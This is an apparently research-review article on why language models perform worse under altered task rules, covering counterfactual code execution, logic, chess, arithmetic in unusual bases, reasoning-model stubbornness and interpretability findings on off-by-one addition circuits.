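A researcher could easily write ordinary Python programs that require the same work as the ThonPy ones. The ThonPy expression `lst[len(lst)//2]` gives the same result as `lst[len(lst)//2 - 1]` in ordinary Python whenever the list has at least two elements. Rewriting each of the 113 test cases in this way would add a few subtractions to the Python code. If a model did as well on the rewritten programs as on the originals, the extra work could hardly explain its trouble with ThonPy.

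For chess, Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing models on rare positions that could arise in a real game and that match the familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. They also suggest writing the board in other ways, and giving the model a complete list of legal moves to choose from. With the list, the model wouldn't have to find the legal moves itself, so any remaining difference would have to come from choosing among them.

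The most direct way to test whether a drop comes from a harder rule or an unfamiliar one is to train a model on each rule. A researcher could train one small model on programs that count from zero and an identical model on the same programs rewritten to count from one, then test each under the other's rule. If accuracy fell by about the same amount in both, neither rule would be harder, and the drop would come from the mismatch with each model's training. This experiment is affordable only with small models, so it could show that two rules are equally difficult but not why a large commercial model fails.

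For large models, researchers can count the wrong answers that match the old rule, since extra work and missing skills should produce many different errors. An old-rule answer immediately after a correct check is especially strong evidence of habit, because the model has just handled the new rule correctly. But people who slip back into an old habit make the same kind of error, so even this pattern would show how strong the habit is without showing that the model lacks a general procedure.

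## Does reasoning before answering close the gap?

In 2023, writing out its steps raised GPT-4's scores under changed rules in SET, logic, chess and running programs. In chess and in running programs the gap still grew, because the scores under the usual rules rose more. These are Wu and colleagues' figures, in per cent:

| Task | Usual rules: direct | Usual rules: chain of thought | Changed rules: direct | Changed rules: chain of thought | Drop: direct | Drop: chain of thought |
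|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 | 39.0 |
| Logic | 93.8 | 98.8 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
| Chess openings | 73.8 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 34.2 |
| Running programs | 58.4 | 73.5 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 39.8 | 48.7 |

With reasoning before answering, the gap narrowed only where the default score was already at or near its maximum. GPT-4 already scored perfectly in ordinary SET, so any improvement under the new rule had to narrow the gap.

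In all three tasks, the chain of thought removed a larger share of GPT-4's errors under the usual rules than under the altered ones. In chess, it removed about half of the errors on the usual board and 7% of them after the swap. In running programs, it removed 36% of the errors in Python and 8% in ThonPy. Even in logic, where the gap narrowed, it removed four of the five errors on the original problems but only a third of those on the rewritten ones.

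Most of the gains under changed rules were also small. GPT-4 got seven more of the 113 ThonPy cases right, and its gain in chess was within sampling error. SET was the exception, perhaps because the new rule leaves two candidate cards, and a model that writes both down can look for each on the board.

In some of the study's other tasks, a chain of thought lowered some of GPT-4's scores. On the compass task, it raised the score for default directions from 79% to 98% but lowered the score for randomly assigned directions from 34% to 13%. On the ukulele task, it lowered the score for standard tuning from 39.8% to 20.4% and raised the average for altered tunings from about 2% to 10%. The ukulele gap shrank largely because GPT-4 got worse at standard tuning.

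Wu and colleagues suggest that asking a model to think step by step may lead it to treat an easy task as a hard one. Alternatively, the model may have memorized the answers without knowing how to derive them. GPT-4 added less accurately in base eight when it wrote out its steps, which fits the second explanation.

### Sixteen worked examples

A request for steps leaves the model to find the right ones. The solved sums that Wu and colleagues put before each addition problem also showed the working. These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit addition, in per cent:

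| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

One example nearly closed the gap in base eight. In the rarer base nine, sixteen examples raised the score from 38.6% to 88.4%, still 11.5 points below base ten. One example lowered the scores in bases 11 and 16, possibly because those bases use letters as digits.

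Wu and colleagues conclude that more examples would be unlikely to remove the gap, since the benefit was levelling off. The evidence for this is stronger in base 9, where going from eight examples to sixteen cut errors by less than a fifth. In base 11, the same increase cut errors by more than a third, so further examples might have kept helping there.

They ran this experiment only on addition and limit their conclusion to it. Addition suits the method because every two-digit sum follows the same few steps, so sixteen examples cover almost everything the next sum requires. Programs vary much more. A worked ThonPy program that slices a list doesn't demonstrate `range` or dictionaries, so a researcher would have to choose the examples carefully and write out different steps for each. The arithmetic scores don't show how far such examples would raise the 24.8% in ThonPy.

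### Common and rare variants in o1

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on common and rare variants of five tasks, and it did about equally well on both. In one task, the model had to form an acronym from the first letters of several words in the common variant and from their second letters in the rare one.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier paper by McCoy and colleagues, covers seven pairs of common and rare task variants. Older models did substantially better on the common variant in all seven. McCoy and colleagues regard the results of Wu and colleagues as a special case of this pattern. They think models do better on tasks that are more common in text, even when no version is the default. For instance, models were more accurate with common linear functions than with rare ones, although no particular linear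 function is standard.

o1 scored 100% and 99.9% on the two kinds of acronym. With scores so high, the tests left little room for a difference to appear. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, it did better with a shift of 13 letters than with a shift of 12, but only when the hidden message was an unlikely piece of text.

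The sorting result is the stronger of the two, because comparing two words takes the same work in either order. Besides being common, a shift of 13 gives the same letter in both directions because the alphabet has 26 letters, so a model that shifts the wrong way still gets the right letter, which isn't true for a shift of 12.

o1 also used far more tokens in its hidden chain of thought for the rare acronyms and the rare cipher than for the common ones, even though its accuracy on the common and rare variants of each task was nearly identical. In the other three tasks, it used about as many tokens for the rare variant as for the common one.

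### Altered problems that look familiar

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to solve the usual version of a problem instead of the altered one. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition-style mathematics questions and wrote 80 variations on ten classic puzzles. In one, Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits starts with a permanently infertile pair, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

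The researchers paired ordinary models with reasoning models, or with the same model in its reasoning mode. They asked every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between a short chain of thought and a long one. The table shows the percentage of altered problems that each model solved, for six of the pairs. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics questions.

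| Ordinary and reasoning version | Puzzles: ordinary | Puzzles: reasoning | AIME: ordinary | AIME: reasoning | MATH500: ordinary | MATH500: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 43 | 30 | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 43 | 21 | 54 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54 | 51 | 46 | 40 | 47 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 52 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
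| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 30 | 38 | 46 | 42 | 41 | 35 |

The reasoning versions usually did worse, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are 3 to 5 points on the puzzles and roughly 5 to 8 on the mathematics. The losses are clearest for the two Qwen3 models and for Claude on the puzzles.

For Qwen3-32B, Jang and colleagues also report scores on unaltered questions and with limits on the length of the reasoning, which makes it possible to calculate a drop:

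| Limit on reasoning | AIME: original | AIME: altered | Drop | MATH500: original | MATH500: altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2,000 tokens) | 28.7 | 51.5 | −22.8 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 26.0 |
| Medium (6,000 or 4,000) | 50.0 | 39.7 | 10.3 | 76.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| High (10,000 or 6,000) | 57.4 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 81.0 | 34.0 | 47.0 |
| None | 72.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 85.5 | 30.6 | 54.9 |

As the reasoning limit rose, the model's scores improved on the original questions and fell on the altered ones. The gap between the two scores at any one limit is hard to interpret, because an added condition can make a question much easier. At the lowest limit, the model did better on the altered AIME questions than on the originals. But the altered questions were the same at every limit, so their difficulty cannot explain why the score on them fell from 51.5% to 29.6% as the limit rose.

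A failure to notice the change does not explain Qwen3-32B's results on the puzzles either. Jang and colleagues had another language model read the start of each answer and judge whether it took the altered condition into account. It judged that 84% of Qwen3-32B's answers without reasoning and 96% of those with reasoning did so, yet Qwen3-32B solved far fewer puzzles with reasoning. The researchers also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Chains that ended in a wrong answer increasingly resembled the original solution as they went on.

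The ThonPy prompt makes clear that the language is invented, but in these tests an altered detail, such as an infertile pair of rabbits in a famous puzzle about breeding, could be a mistake. In another puzzle, a model took the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a typing error. A user who had made an error might be glad of the correction. When Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions, its score on the altered AIME questions rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Distrust of the question probably caused some of the failures, but most of the gap remained even with the hint.

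### Rules that a model has to infer

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* reaches a similar-sounding conclusion about a different ability, inferring rules from examples. The researchers invented special rules for chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and mixed them with ordinary ones. The model was not told any of the rules and had to state them after seeing a short record of play. In the chess game, four types of piece moved in ordinary ways and four in special ways, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

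Four of the eight models were non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four were reasoning models (o3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ 32B and Grok-3-Mini). Most of the eight identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time on one of the special chess rules, while the reasoning models paired with them were right less than 25% of the time. The reasoning models also did worse on the special rules of the other games.

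The researchers classified the errors of three reasoning models. About half of the chess errors came from arithmetic that made no sense for the task, such as treating the pieces as numbers. In most of the others, the model generalized from too few moves or made up a rule that nothing in the record supported.

They also offer a mathematical account, in which each step of reasoning corrects a belief. For a belief that is a single number, it amounts to

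new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise,

where α measures how well the step addresses the problem and γ how far the model shifts its belief. A well-aimed step shrinks the error, and a misdirected one, with α below zero, enlarges it. The researchers derive an ideal number of steps, beyond which further reasoning does harm. However, if γ and the distributions of α and the noise are the same at every step, this equation makes the average squared error either fall throughout or rise throughout. A turning point requires something to change along the way, for example later steps being worse than earlier ones. That may well happen in real models, but the equation alone does not establish it.

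The pairs of models are also uneven. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the version of R1 in the study, so part of the difference could come from size. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested, yet it judged whether each answer matched the true rule. When the researchers gave the reasoning models a template for their steps, worked examples that avoided arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%. The form of the reasoning was therefore at least partly responsible for the models' errors on those rules.

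None of this measures how well a model applies a rule it has read. A model might fail to work out how a piece moves from a few examples and still move it correctly once the prompt describes the rule. The same distinction applies to Louapre (2026), *Can LLMs play the game of science?*, a benchmark in which 12 newer models try to discover a hidden card rule by proposing cards and receiving feedback.

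### Stated rules in code, logic and games

When the prompt states the rules, reasoning models do best on code. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly ran almost all the short C\* programs with swapped operators, but far fewer of the long, randomly generated ones. Unlike the rabbit puzzle, a C\* program has no famous solution for the model to revert to, which may be why long reasoning did not mislead it on the short programs.

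In logic, o3-mini's gap almost vanished on syllogisms but not on FOLIO. Joishy and colleagues also looked for the steps in models' chains of thought that most affected the final answer. With an ordinary prompt, these were mainly steps where the model recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. With Flag & Reason, in which the model is first asked about belief, they were mainly steps that planned or carried out the deduction. A chain of thought can therefore give a model more opportunities to bring in beliefs it should set aside.

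There is less evidence on games. More reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5's illegal chess moves, but this was tested under the ordinary rules. *TTT-Bench* tests reasoning models on four games similar to tic-tac-toe, and models that excel at hard mathematics often fail at them. That finding compares performance on games with performance on mathematics, not performance under a game's new rules with performance under its usual ones.

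A limited search found no rerun of Wu and colleagues' logic, chess or SET tests on models from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. For arithmetic, Yang and colleagues use sums in bases 8 and 16. A model is more likely to have learned these bases alongside base 10 than to have learned bases 9 and 11.

Some of the most recent evidence comes from *The Illusion of What If* (2026), in which six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote open-ended answers about what would follow from imagined premises. All were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. The study compares models and subject areas rather than true and false premises, so it does not show how much a false premise lowers performance.

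### Short problems and long ones

When a reasoning model scores about the same under both sets of rules, the gap may have closed, or the problems may be too short to reveal it. Suppose a model makes no mistakes under the usual rules but misapplies a changed rule once in a thousand uses. On problems that use the rule ten times, it would score 99%, which few tests could distinguish from a perfect score. On problems that use it 500 times, it would score about 61% if its errors were independent.

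Even a perfect score on the ThonPy execution test would not rule out such a gap. A model that got all 113 cases right could still have a true failure rate as high as about 2.6%, at 95% confidence, and the rate would probably be higher on longer programs.

Equal accuracy can also depend on how much reasoning a model is allowed. With a tight enough limit on tokens, o1 would probably do worse on the rare acronyms than on the common ones.

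## What do the drops reveal about what the model has learned?

The correct value of `"qrstu"[4]` in ThonPy is t. A model that answers u has probably counted from zero, as under the old rule, while one that answers q has made some other mistake. Both answers lower the score equally, so the kind of error can reveal more about what a model has learned than the size of the drop.

### Four explanations of a drop

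At least four things could be happening when a model does worse under a changed rule:

- It recalls stored answers to familiar problems instead of working them out.
- It has a procedure with the default rule built in, such as a way of running Python that can only count from zero.
- It has a general procedure with a setting for the rule, but its prior sometimes pulls the setting back to the default.
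- It has a general procedure and adopts the new rule, but makes more slips on unfamiliar material.

Only stored answers and a built-in rule fit the definition of memorization. The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Typical error | Longer problems | Operator swap and symbol replacement | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Default answer on familiar items, anything on the rest | Default score falls too, because few long problems recur | Replacement at least as hard | Little help |
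| Built-in rule | Default answer, even on new items | Altered score is near zero at any length | Swap much harder | Little help |
| Pull of the prior | Default rule at some steps | Gap grows at first | Swap harder | Much help |
| Slips | Scattered | Gap grows at first | Replacement at least as hard | Gradual help |

A model that has learned a rule should still apply it fairly well after symbols are replaced, since it can translate each unknown character and carry on as usual. If it relies on stored answers instead, its performance should drop, because the rewritten program no longer resembles anything in its training data.

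Errors are harder to classify when a problem uses the new rule several times. For example, in the short C\* program whose correct final value was 2, a model that reverted to the usual meaning of only one or two operators would answer 4 or 8. These answers match neither set of rules, but they come from partly applying the old one. No mixture of the two sets produces 3, so that answer must be a slip.

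Scores alone cannot separate slips from the pull of the prior, even if researchers test problems of many lengths. Suppose a problem uses the new rule k times. Each time, the model goes back to the old rule with probability q and makes an unrelated slip with probability s. If these errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, then

accuracy = [(1 − q)(1 − s)]^k.

If one model's only error is reverting to the original rule 9% of the time, and another's only error is slipping 9% of the time, they get the same score at every length and differ only in their wrong answers.

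A model can make both kinds of error in one task. When Wu and colleagues asked for drawings turned on their side or upside down, GPT-4 drew some objects the usual way up, which is a default answer. It turned others but drew them more crudely. GPT-3.5 wrote valid code for 99% of the upright drawings but only 62% to 75% of the turned ones. The drawing language's syntax did not change, so following an old rule cannot explain the invalid programs.

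### What the errors in code suggest

Memorized answers cannot explain the drops on randomly generated C\* programs, which are hundreds of lines long and almost certainly absent from the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran most of them correctly under the standard rules, but its accuracy fell by 43 points when the operators were swapped.

Weaker models seem more like they are applying a built-in rule. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* reports the average share of variables per program that each model got right. On the human-written programs, the four non-reasoning models got between 61% and 89% right with the standard rules, depending on the model, the notation and whether it used a chain of thought. Under the swap, they all fell to between 28% and 39%, and a model that was much better at ordinary programs had almost no advantage.

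We would expect this if the models kept the usual meanings and got credit only for variables that the swap doesn't affect, such as those set to a fixed number. General trouble with operators is a less likely cause, because the same models got 41% to 78% of the variables right when unknown symbols replaced the operators. A researcher could check by running the swapped programs as ordinary C and measuring what share of the variables still match the correct answers under the swap. If the share is about a third, these models probably ignored the swap almost completely.

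QwQ 32B ran 71% of the swapped programs correctly with one notation for the rules, but 7% with the small-step notation. It must have been able to run programs under swapped rules, so a built-in rule doesn't explain the drop, and something about the small-step notation got in the way. GPT-4 got 91% of single ThonPy expressions right, which also suggests a tendency to revert to the default rules, unless it was copying the examples in the prompt.

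Slips or trouble finding the right definition probably cause some errors too, since models also lose points on unfamiliar symbols.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* sorts errors by type. On the human-written set, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B classified a broken program as sound 549 times. Its accuracy scores imply about 505 errors of all types under the swap and about 165 in the other conditions combined. Even if all 165 were broken programs classified as sound, at least roughly 380 of the errors under the swap, or three quarters, must have been too.

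A model that ignored the swap would make many such errors. It would read 324 divisions by zero as multiplications, and it might misread a swapped comparison and conclude that a broken line never runs. The pattern therefore fits a default reading, but the study's counts combine all the conditions, so they do not show how many errors that reading caused.

Errors were more varied on the randomly generated programs. The strongest models each cited the wrong rule between 597 and 1,003 times, compared with 63 to 169 times on the human-written programs, and wrongly judged 341 to 453 sound programs to be broken. More slips on long, unusual programs would produce this pattern. However, these totals include results for ordinary C\*, where accuracy also fell as programs grew longer.

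### What the errors in logic suggest

When a model judges whether an argument is valid, there is only one possible wrong answer, but researchers can still compare its errors with what it has learned about the world. If the errors were random, about half would match the real-world truth of the conclusion, with the model calling an argument valid when its conclusion is true and invalid when it is false.

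*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* provides the necessary breakdown for syllogisms built from ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. These are the percentages that two models judged correctly:

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
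| Valid | Believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid | Believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |

When Qwen2.5 answered directly, about 97% of its errors agreed with belief, with the four kinds of argument weighted equally. Random mistakes cannot explain this pattern. The model has evidently stored whether the conclusion is true. It is unlikely to have stored answers to the arguments themselves, since it would have to remember verdicts on arbitrary combinations of premises.

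A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions from 61% to 93%. The model could therefore judge most of these arguments, and belief bias explains its answers without one better than a complete lack of logical ability does. About nine in ten of Qwen3's remaining errors with a chain of thought were rejections of valid arguments, including some with believable conclusions. These errors seem to reflect a general tendency to judge arguments invalid as well as belief bias.

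### What the errors in games suggest

The chess test is the least informative. GPT-4's score after the swap was near chance, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions cannot show whether the model judged moves by the usual board, guessed, or lost track of the pieces.

Wrong answers in SET are more informative. In the earlier example, answering with a green striped squiggle numbered 3 would show that the model had applied the old rule. Answering with the same card, but numbered 1 or 2, whichever is missing from the board, would show that it had applied the new rule and failed to check the board. A card with the wrong colour, shape or shading would be a different mistake. GPT-4 scored 61%, so it did not always apply the old rule, which would have scored zero, but the score does not show which of these errors made up the other 39%.

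More reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5's illegal moves in random chess positions, and most of the remaining ones came when the player was in check. This fits a model that follows a general procedure but tends to make one kind of mistake. But the games used the standard rules, so the result is not evidence that the model reverts to familiar rules when the rules change.

### How models represent validity and plausibility

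Even the detailed results for syllogisms show only what the models answered. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* also examines how judgments of validity and plausibility relate inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

They recorded each model's activations just before it gave its verdict on an argument. At each layer, or stage of processing, these activations form a long list of numbers, called a vector. They averaged the vectors for arguments that the model judged valid, did the same for those it judged invalid, and subtracted:

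validity vector = average for "valid" − average for "invalid".

They made a plausibility vector in the same way, from statements that the model judged true or false. To test whether the vectors affected the model's answers, they used a technique called steering. They added the validity vector to the model's activations when it was about to judge an argument invalid, and subtracted the vector when it was about to judge an argument valid. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering reversed almost none of the judgments when applied at early layers and nearly all of them at some late layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgments of truth.

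Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when their directions are unrelated, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the study's two main models, the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64. As controls, the researchers made vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is a broader category than another. Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't arise simply because all the tasks ask for one of two answers.

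At some late layers, adding the plausibility vector could also make a model accept an argument it had judged invalid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. Qwen3-14B, whose judgments depended less on belief than Qwen2.5's, had fewer layers where the vectors had these effects.

Across models and prompts, greater similarity went with a larger content effect, which is accuracy when belief and logic agree minus accuracy when they conflict. The effect was about 5.6 percentage points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity, but this estimate is based on only 57 combinations of models and prompts. A chain of thought reduced the effect without significantly changing the similarity, so overlapping representations do not make biased answers inevitable.

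The researchers also tried to remove the bias by shifting Qwen2.5's activations toward those typical of judging validity and away from those typical of judging plausibility. At the most suitable layer, this reduced the content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2, but overall accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% where belief and logic conflict and fell from about 99% to 86% where they agree.

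Belief had apparently been supplying many of the model's correct answers too, as it may have done in the FOLIO test. If belief had only interfered with a sound procedure, removing it should have raised accuracy on the arguments that conflicted with it without lowering accuracy on the rest. The steering could also have damaged the model's reasoning, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that a high default score can depend on belief even when the model has some logical ability.

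### Inside off-by-one addition

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how models handle a changed rule in arithmetic. They showed each model sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3, which is 7 under the changed rule instead of the usual 6. The model had to infer the rule from the examples, whereas Wu and colleagues stated it.

All six models they tested learned to add the extra one, and did better with more examples. Ye and colleagues looked most closely at Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google. They wanted to know which of its attention heads produce the extra one. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. Their method, path patching, works as follows:

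1. Give the model an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and an altered one (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and record its activations for both.
2. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary prompt.
3. Let this change affect a chosen later part of the model, and measure how far the model's preference moves from 7 back toward 6.

If F is the model's raw score for 6 minus its raw score for 7, the effect of the replacement is

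r = (F after replacement − F altered) / (F altered − F ordinary).

An r of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and an r of −100% means the model's preference returned completely to ordinary addition. For one representative head, r was −27%.

Ye and colleagues repeated this procedure, tracing the effects backward, and found three groups of heads. The first group acts at each answer in the examples and draws on the equals sign just before it, where the model has already worked out the ordinary sum. The researchers think these heads register that the model predicted 2 but the example gave 3. The second group acts at the last equals sign, drawing on the earlier answers and passing on the instruction to add one. The third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine this information into the final answer.

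To test this account, they gave the model 16 examples and replaced the outputs of the six main heads in the second group with their outputs from ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

They also tested whether the heads could produce the change in a prompt that did not call for it. After "2=2", a model should continue "3=" with 3. When they added the outputs that the six heads and three weaker ones had produced on the altered sums, the model's preference moved toward 4. Each head contributed part of the change. For example, one made the next number up more likely, and another made the original number less likely.

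### A default answer with a correction

Gemma thus appears to work out the usual answer and then correct it, which none of the four explanations covers. The result looks like a general procedure when the correction works and like a built-in rule when it fails.

The same six heads also contributed when the model added in base 8. If the last digits of two numbers add up to 8 or more, and the answer still has two digits, the correct answer in base 8 is 2 more than the one in base 10. For example, 25+16 is 43 in base 8 and 41 in base 10. If the last digits add up to less than 8, the two answers are the same.

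Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 32 examples before each question. When the base-ten answer needed no correction, Gemma gave it 93% of the time. When the last digits added up to 8 or 9, it was right 16% of the time and gave the base-ten answer 68% of the time. When they added up to 10 or more, it was right 14% of the time and gave the base-ten answer 83% of the time. With the six heads disabled, it gave the base-ten answer every time.

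This would give an accuracy of roughly 60% on randomly chosen digits, which might be mistaken for a moderate ability to add in base 8. Wu and colleagues excluded sums with the same answer in both bases, and Gemma would score about 15% with those sums removed.

Because a model can reach an answer by correcting its default one, improvement from worked examples is also weaker evidence of a general procedure. Sixteen solved sums more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9. Stored answers can hardly explain this gain, but the examples could have taught GPT-4 to correct base-ten sums rather than to add directly in base 9. However, GPT-4's examples showed each step of the working and Gemma's showed only answers, so the two models may have used different methods.

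The study has other limits. Off-by-one addition is ordinary addition plus one, so the natural way to do it is to correct the usual answer. This is less true of chess or a long program. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit they found doesn't account for all of the model's behaviour. They found similar groups of heads in three other small models, though the evidence for the last group was weak in one.

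### What behaviour alone can establish

Suppose two models score 90% in Python and 45% in ThonPy. One can count from any number, but goes back to counting from zero half the time. The other has learned separate procedures from Python and R, and chooses the wrong one half the time. If each program contains only one index, the models' scores drop by the same amount and they make the same kind of error.

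A new rule, such as starting lists at two, would distinguish the flexible model from the one with two fixed procedures. The flexible model should still get about half as many answers right as in Python, while the other should fail almost every time. But a model that counted from zero and then corrected the answer could also pass this test, and might behave just like the flexible model.

Researchers could look for the difference inside an open model by applying path patching to ThonPy. They would run the model on the same short program twice, once with a description of Python and once with a description of ThonPy, and swap activations between the runs. If the model first computes u and later changes it to t, a patch that disables the correction should restore u. If it sets the starting number before counting, the patch that affects the answer should be earlier, where the model processes the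 description.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* cites Jin and Rinard (2024), who found that models trained to predict the text of programs developed internal representations of how those programs run. Such representations could support a general procedure, but their existence does not show whether they change when a prompt redefines an operator.

### Is it domain-specific memorization?

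The drops suggest that many models depend on the default condition. Wu and colleagues compare the drop to the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Such a gap shows that an ability has not fully carried over, but not that the model has stored answers or lacks a general procedure.

In code, a built-in rule could reasonably explain why some models score almost zero when operators are swapped, but it doesn't explain Gemini's results on short programs. In logic, belief clearly affects the answers, but the chain-of-thought results show that the models can often reason without relying on it. GPT-4 must have made at least some use of the new rule to get its results in SET, while its chess score fits almost any of the explanations.

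There is even less evidence that the memorization is specific to each domain. Ranking the drops by size cannot show this, because the order changes with the measure and the tasks differ in difficulty. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that different tasks share part of the mechanism for departing from the default. Disabling the six attention heads they found using an addition task also made Gemma much worse at a letter cipher and at multiple-choice questions that required the letter after the correct one. A model's knowledge of chess or Python is presumably specific to that domain, but its ability to override that knowledge may be shared across domains.
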